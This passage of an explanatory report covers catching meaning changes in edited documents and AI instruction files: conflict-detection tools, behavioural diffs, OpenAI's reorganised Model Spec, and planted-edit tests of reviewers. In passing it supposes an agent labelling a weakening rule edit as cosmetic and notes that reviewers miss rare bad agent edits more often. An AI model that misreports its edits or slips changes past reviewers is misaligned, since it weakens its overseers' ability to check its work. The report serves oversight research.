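Vaithilingam and colleagues tested their tool's conflict detection on four lists of 30 to 65 passages, using 78 prepared changes. A change typically conflicted with two to four passages, and at most 25. They compared the tool with two simpler methods. One gave a language model the whole list and asked which passages conflicted with the change. The other adapted InkSync's approach, in which the model writes its replacements directly.

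Semantic Commit found 1.6 times as large a share of the true conflicts as the first method, which simply shows the model everything, and 2.2 times as large a share as the second. But it also raised more false alarms than the first method, whose flags were right 1.6 times as often. The two tied on a score that combines both kinds of error. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might miss fewer conflicts when reading a list this short.

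The trade-off was deliberate, because users in two small pilot studies regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic but could dismiss a false one with a quick look. In the pilots, the coloured marks also sometimes drew people's attention entirely away from the unmarked passages. If the tool misses a conflict, its users may therefore be less likely to find it than someone reading a plain list.

#### How people reviewed the conflicts

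In the main study, 12 people each used Semantic Commit for one task and ChatGPT's Canvas, an editor with a chat assistant, for another. In each task, they added three pieces of information to a list of 30 items, which was either a game design or an AI's memories of a user's finances.

Six people always started by checking for conflicts without any proposed edits. Five of them then made only local changes, passage by passage. Another five always asked for the changes at once and reviewed them afterwards. Four people, some from each group, skimmed the flags first to dismiss false alarms.

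With Canvas, eight people relied mainly on instructions that applied to the whole document. In 18 cases, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of these the person accepted the result without checking further. This is probably the study's most useful warning for reviewers, since the result looks the same whether the tool missed every conflict or there were none.

Participants said they felt more in control with Semantic Commit and did not report a significantly higher workload. But with only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in workload. It recorded people's actions, their opinions and whether they finished in time, but did not measure whether their final lists contained fewer contradictions.

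Conflict detection would probably miss the softened rule about test results, because "Where appropriate, check with the team" contradicts nothing else in the file. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing the rule with its old wording, and a claim-by-claim comparison could label the duty "weaker".

### Two readers

The people who maintain an instruction file and the model that acts on it can respond very differently to the same edit. The blog post *Semantic Diff for Prompts* cites an earlier study of small changes to prompts. Adding one space at the end of a prompt changed more than 500 of the model's answers across a benchmark, and turning a question into a statement changed more than 900. Asking for a particular output format changed at least 10% of the answers on every task.

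No reviewer would object to an extra space. But these figures are second-hand, and the post doesn't give the total number of answers, so the 500 that changed could be a large or small share. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse. The result for output formats is easier to interpret because it is a percentage. People who maintain instruction files also change output formats routinely.

The post also describes the opposite case, in which a team splits a long instruction into bullet points or moves a list of tools to the top, and the model's test results barely change. This is plausible, but the post gives no data for it, so its claim that the size of an edit and its effect on behaviour are "almost uncorrelated" is hard to assess. Deleting half the rules in a file surely tends to matter more than deleting a comma. For the amended Thai laws, the size of an edit correlated modestly with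 its effect on models' answers, and something similar may be true here.

No recent study seems to measure both the size of each real edit to an instruction file and how much the edit changes a model's behaviour. Such a study looks feasible, since Vaithilingam and colleagues point to public collections with hundreds of rule lists for coding agents. Researchers could collect successive versions of these lists and run an agent on the same tasks with each version.

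### Behavioural diffs

A team can also test edits to its own instruction files with a *behavioural diff*, which runs the old and new versions on the same test cases and compares what the model does. Vaithilingam and colleagues did something similar while building their tool, checking changes to its prompts against their benchmarks. When the prompts were too strict, the tool almost never marked a passage as ambiguous, and when they were too general, it flagged nearly everything.

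For the rule about test results, the team could give the agent several requests, run each one 20 times with each version of the file, and count how often the agent asks before editing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Asks first, old rule | Asks first, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in the report | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Make the summary of results read more smoothly | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
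| Replace an old test result with a new one | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The team would learn from the second row that the edit had changed the agent's behavior, even if everyone who read the new rule had thought the edit only improved the wording. The third row is less clear because a model's output varies from run to run. Running the old version twice would show how much difference to expect by chance.

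It helps to count a definite action, such as asking a question or deleting a file. The blog post also suggests comparing the embeddings of the model's answers, but a reversed claim can have an embedding very similar to the original's.

Another of the post's suggestions seems more useful. The person proposing an edit states in advance whether it should change no behaviour, one kind of behaviour, or behaviour in general, and a program checks this against the test results. An agent that edits an instruction file could be required to make the same statement. If it called the new rule a cosmetic edit, the second row would contradict it.

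A behavioural diff can catch changes that are hard to see on the page, such as a rule losing influence because someone moved it, or two distant rules that now conflict. It can also give some reassurance about a large rewrite. But it doesn't identify which edit caused a difference. To find out, the team would have to undo the edits one at a time and repeat the tests.

It also reveals nothing about situations that the tests leave out. Suppose an edit changes what the model does in one request out of 100. The post recommends starting with 50 cases from real use. If the team picks them at random, the chance that none of them is affected is

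0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the team would probably see no difference. Many strict rules exist for rare events. A rule about deleting files may apply only once a month, so a random sample of requests could easily miss it. The team should therefore write a few test cases for every rule the diff marks as changed, as well as sampling from ordinary use.

Even with good test cases, the results apply only to the model tested. The current model may keep asking before every change despite "where appropriate", while its replacement may ask only when it judges that asking is appropriate. If a person would read the new rule as weaker, the team should treat the edit as a change of meaning even when the tests show no difference.

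### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a version of the Model Spec that is hard to compare with earlier versions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" and drops most of the rules about style.

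The new name alone would cause a line diff to mark many lines. In the October 2025 version, the section on controlling side effects has nine paragraphs, not counting lists and examples, and five of them contain "the assistant". If each paragraph is one line, a line diff would mark those five as changed even if OpenAI had edited nothing else. Moved passages would add more marks.

The most consequential edit to the Model Spec's section on side effects may be a change of one word. Each section of the Spec has a level of authority. In OpenAI (2025), no developer or user could override a "root" rule, but either could explicitly override a "user" rule. The section, which covers side effects such as deleting files, sending emails and spending money, was at the root level in October 2025. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a line from OpenAI's changelog that makes it a user-level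 principle. In a line diff, this could be a single changed label among hundreds of harmless edits.

The demotion's practical effect is unclear. Mowshowitz regrets it, but reports that the AI model Opus found no functional change, given what users could already do. That is partly right, because the 2025 version already let the user and the model agree on which side effects were acceptable. But the same section also instructed the model to avoid disrupting "non-users". If the new section still covers them, a user may now be able to waive a protection meant for other people, although other root rules against harm would still apply.

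One rule from the section shows how moved text can mislead a reader. The 2025 version told the model to "act as if side effects will manifest in reality", even in a simulation or a test. The new version keeps the rule in different words, telling GPT to "treat the side effects of its actions as real", including in apparent tests. A reader who looked for the old sentence might conclude that OpenAI had dropped the rule. KIberblick places the new sentence in a new section on human oversight, and Mowshowitz lists it as a root-level rule. So the rule seems to have kept its authority, although its former section did not.

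OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another update in August 2026, between the October 2025 text and the reorganisation, so some of the rewording could date from that update.

Diffs were useful to some readers. Mowshowitz, who had already covered an earlier version in depth, worked through the new one from a diff in a Google document, skipping most of the rewording to concentrate on what looked new and important. A reader without that background would struggle to pick out the same changes, and would probably depend more on OpenAI's own descriptions.

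Those descriptions can mislead too. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI counted cuts to guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious" as removing style guidance, although these had been whole user-level sections and covered more than style. A reviewer who filtered out style edits would have missed those cuts.

Some fairly simple preparation would make the comparison easier. Before computing the diff, a program could replace "the assistant" with "GPT" in the old version, except where "assistant" is a technical label for a type of message, so that the diff doesn't mark the name change. It could then match sections by content instead of position. A separate list of every section's old and new authority level would show the demotion of the side-effects section on its own line.

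A behavioural diff is harder to run on the Spec than on a system prompt, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec. Editing the published text does not immediately change what a deployed model does, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A team could put each version of the side-effects section in a model's prompt and compare the results, but the model's training would influence both results. Comparing models trained on the two versions would be a better test, though their behaviour could also differ for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

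## How to test whether a review process catches meaning changes

A team can measure how many meaning changes its reviewers miss only if somebody already knows where the changes are. The simplest way is to plant them, as Schroter and colleagues did with faults in medical papers. A test of document edits also needs harmless edits, because reviewers have to find the few changes that matter among many that don't.

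### Building the test

The test could go like this:

1. Choose about ten real documents of the kind the reviewers usually check, and decide which reader matters for each.
2. Write meaning-changing edits of every kind, from deleted hedges to moved caveats.
3. Add cosmetic edits of similar length in similar places.
4. Make several versions of each document, spread the planted edits across them, and keep one version with only cosmetic edits.
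5. Assign reviewers at random to versions and to displays, such as a plain word diff and a list of meaning changes.
6. Ask for an ordinary review at normal speed.
7. Count a hit when a reviewer objects to a planted change of meaning, and a false alarm when a reviewer objects to a cosmetic edit as if it changed the meaning.

Good planted edits are hard to write. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was far too easy to catch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71 of the 100. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions, so a test that only swaps words would leave out some of the hardest cases.

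*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on planted errors at three levels of severity. Nearly every reviewer found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The share of planted edits that reviewers catch therefore depends on which edits are planted as well as on the reviewers. In the sentence about long conversations, changing "fails" to "often fails" would be a subtle edit, changing it to "may struggle" would be a clearer one, and changing it to "does well" would be blatant.

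The cosmetic edits have to resemble the planted ones. If every planted change is one or two words long and every cosmetic edit is a whole clause, a reviewer can score well by objecting to short edits. The change from "fails" to "may struggle" could be paired with a cosmetic change from "refused" to "turned down", since both replace one word with two. Yang and Wang took a similar precaution with deletions. For each deleted result, they also had a model delete background text whose length was within 20% of the result's.

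Spreading the planted edits across several copies of a document keeps any one copy from looking suspicious. Zubeldia and colleagues divided 12 errors among three copies of each paper, four per copy, and left a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. Each reviewer should see only one version of a document, because a second version would reveal the planted edits.

How much checking a reviewer can do also affects the result. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts with planted errors in financial figures. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the original accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. A person given a whole afternoon to check one page would probably also do much better than in ordinary work.

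The person who scores the reviews should not know which display each reviewer had. The results for each kind of change should stay separate, because a reviewer who is good at finding spelling mistakes may be poor at finding errors of meaning. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports that people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

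Suppose a reviewer objects to 40% of the planted meaning changes and 10% of the cosmetic edits. (All the reviewers' scores in this part are invented.) A standard measure called *sensitivity*, or d', combines the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, −0.25 for 40% and −1.28 for 10%, so for this reviewer

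d' = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03

The idea behind the formula is that every edit makes the reviewer somewhat suspicious, and meaning changes cause more suspicion on average than cosmetic edits. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. d' is the distance between the two averages, so a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of edit apart has a d' of 0.

A second reviewer with a hit rate of 70% who also objects to 31% of the cosmetic edits has a d' of 1.02, almost the same as the first reviewer's. The second reviewer objects more often but is no better at telling the two kinds of edit apart. In a report with 10 meaning changes and 90 cosmetic edits, the first reviewer would make 13 objections, 4 of them right, and the second about 35, 7 of them right. A team might well prefer the second reviewer if a missed meaning change would do serious harm. But if a new display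 produced this difference, it would not have made meaning changes any easier to recognise. A hit rate of 70% with false alarms still at 10% would be a real improvement, with a d' of 1.81.

Litvak's results are hard to interpret for this reason. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors and made 704 comments, while a commercial tool, Reviewer3, caught 30 and made 125. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, so GPT-5.5 could have caught more errors partly because it commented more.

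The formula breaks down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of edits of that type. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted changes then has a hit rate of 97.5%.

### How the tool and the reviewer combine

If a tool flags some edits for the reviewer, the test has to measure the two together. Let t be the share of meaning changes that the tool flags, f the share of those that the reviewer acts on, and u the share of the unflagged ones that the reviewer catches anyway. Then

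share caught = t × f + (1 − t) × u

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool flags 80% of meaning changes, and the reviewer acts on 60% of the flagged ones and 10% of the unflagged ones. The whole process then catches half of the meaning changes (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5), but a team that tested only the tool would report 80%.

Testing the tool and the reviewer separately doesn't show how many meaning changes they will miss together. If the tool misses 20% of the changes and the reviewer misses 60% without it, the team might expect the pair to miss only 12% (0.2 × 0.6). That calculation assumes that the reviewer acts on every correct flag and reads the unflagged edits as carefully as they would without the tool.

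The formula also helps a team decide what to improve. A tool that flagged every meaning change would raise the share caught from 50% to 60%. If the reviewer acted on 80% of the flagged changes instead of 60%, the share would rise to 66%. In this case, clearer descriptions of the flagged edits might help more than a better detector.

Unflagged edits can matter a lot too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment checks in the US food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their error target, even if the AI found every detectable error. When staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases, 25 met it with a weaker AI.

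A second tool may help less than you would expect from its score, because tools tend to miss the same things. Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's results missed 7% of errors, but they would have missed less than 0.1% if each had missed errors independently.

The timing of the flags may also matter. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. Earlier research had found that such marks helped people when the marks were correct but hurt their performance when the marks were wrong. People who searched each scan before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw them from the start, and raised no more false alarms. A team could test the same order with edits by showing the plain diff first and the flags afterwards.

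### How many edits to plant

Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of doubt. If a process truly misses 5% of meaning changes, the chance that it misses none of 60 planted ones is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A team that sees no misses in 60 test edits can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate for edits of that kind is below 5%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. With no misses in n edits, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Yang and Wang's audit found nothing invalid among 59 combinations of rewrites and 20 single rewrites, but the true rates of invalid results could still be as high as 4.95% and 13.9%.

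The miss rate is much less certain for each kind of change than for all the edits together. If sixty planted edits are spread evenly over ten kinds, there are only six of each, and a reviewer who catches all six could still have a true miss rate as high as 39% for that kind. Planting more edits of three or four important kinds is probably better than covering all ten with so few.

Comparing two displays takes more edits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%, a team needs roughly 95 planted edits with each display. For a rise from 40% to 50%, it needs about 385 with each.

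These figures assume that the results are independent, which they often aren't. If ten reviewers all check the same six planted edits, the team has 60 decisions, but one unusually easy edit can produce ten hits. The analysis should allow for this, for example by grouping related results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups its results by planted error, and Zubeldia and colleagues group theirs by paper.

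### The effect of rare targets

A test with many planted edits may also overstate how well the process works, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of visual search. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), 100 students looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of other objects. The table gives the results for the sessions without cameras. A higher criterion means people were more reluctant to report a tool.

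| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The students missed five times as many tools when tools were rare, but their sensitivity hardly changed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. Experience doesn't seem to protect people, since radiologists and airport screeners show similar effects.

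People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The closest evidence for reading comes from *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails carried a cyberattack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock point out that the more attacks software filters out, the more likely people are to miss the rest. Similarly, reviewers could become more likely to miss an agent's bad edits if the agent made fewer of them.

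Nobody seems to have measured the effect for edits to prose, and it could be smaller there. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each decision whether they were right, and document reviewers rarely get that feedback. Some misses are also hasty responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct their answers, though Miyazaki notes that this helped only slightly in harder searches.

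Still, a test in which half the edits change the meaning would probably overstate the share of such changes that reviewers catch in ordinary work, where perhaps one edit in 20 changes the meaning. Planting 60 changes at that rate takes 1,200 edits. Reviewing them would take five hours at 15 seconds per edit, which is roughly the speed of the students in Tao and colleagues' study when they gave no reasons.

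### Planting edits in everyday work

A team can avoid such a long session by planting a few edits in ordinary reviews over several months. Many countries require similar tests in airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

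The planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for two rare letters among similar ones. They found 68.0% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session with extra planted targets. But in another experiment, planting only one of the letters did not help people find the other. If this applies to prose, planting only examples of deleted hedges would not help reviewers notice moved caveats.

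Adding a second reviewer may improve detection as much as planting targets, or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. A team that can assign a second reviewer to its most important documents should probably consider that first.

Planting false statements in real documents is also dangerous. The software should keep a list of the planted edits and restore the correct wording as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone else can read or use the document.

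### Whether the results apply to real edits

Planted edits may differ from the ones an agent makes on its own. Yang and Wang's checker rejected every planted change, but they say this does not estimate how many natural errors it misses. A person who plants an edit knows that it changes the meaning and may make it too easy to spot, whereas an agent's bad edit often appears in the same sentence as several good ones.

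A partial remedy is to collect real edits. The team runs its agent on old documents, has people compare the results closely with the originals, and tests the review process on the meaning changes they find. These changes are more realistic, but they don't include any that people missed. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds and report the results for each separately.

People who expect a test may also look harder. When Miyazaki filmed the students, they missed 30.7% of the rarest targets instead of 33.4%, mainly because they became more willing to report one. The difference is small, but the students knew they were in an experiment whether or not they were filmed. The gap between a formal test and ordinary work could be much larger. Planting edits in everyday work reduces this problem, at least once reviewers stop thinking about them.

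The hardest problem is that people disagree about which edits change the meaning, especially when an edit only shifts certainty slightly. Suppose the team labels 90 edits as cosmetic, but nine of them change the meaning for the chosen reader. A reviewer who judged every edit correctly would flag those nine and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

To limit such mistakes, two or three people who are not taking part in the test should independently label every edit with the chosen reader in mind. The team should keep the edits the labelers disagree about in the test and report the reviewers' decisions on them separately. Removing those edits would leave only the clear cases and make the reviewers look better than they are.
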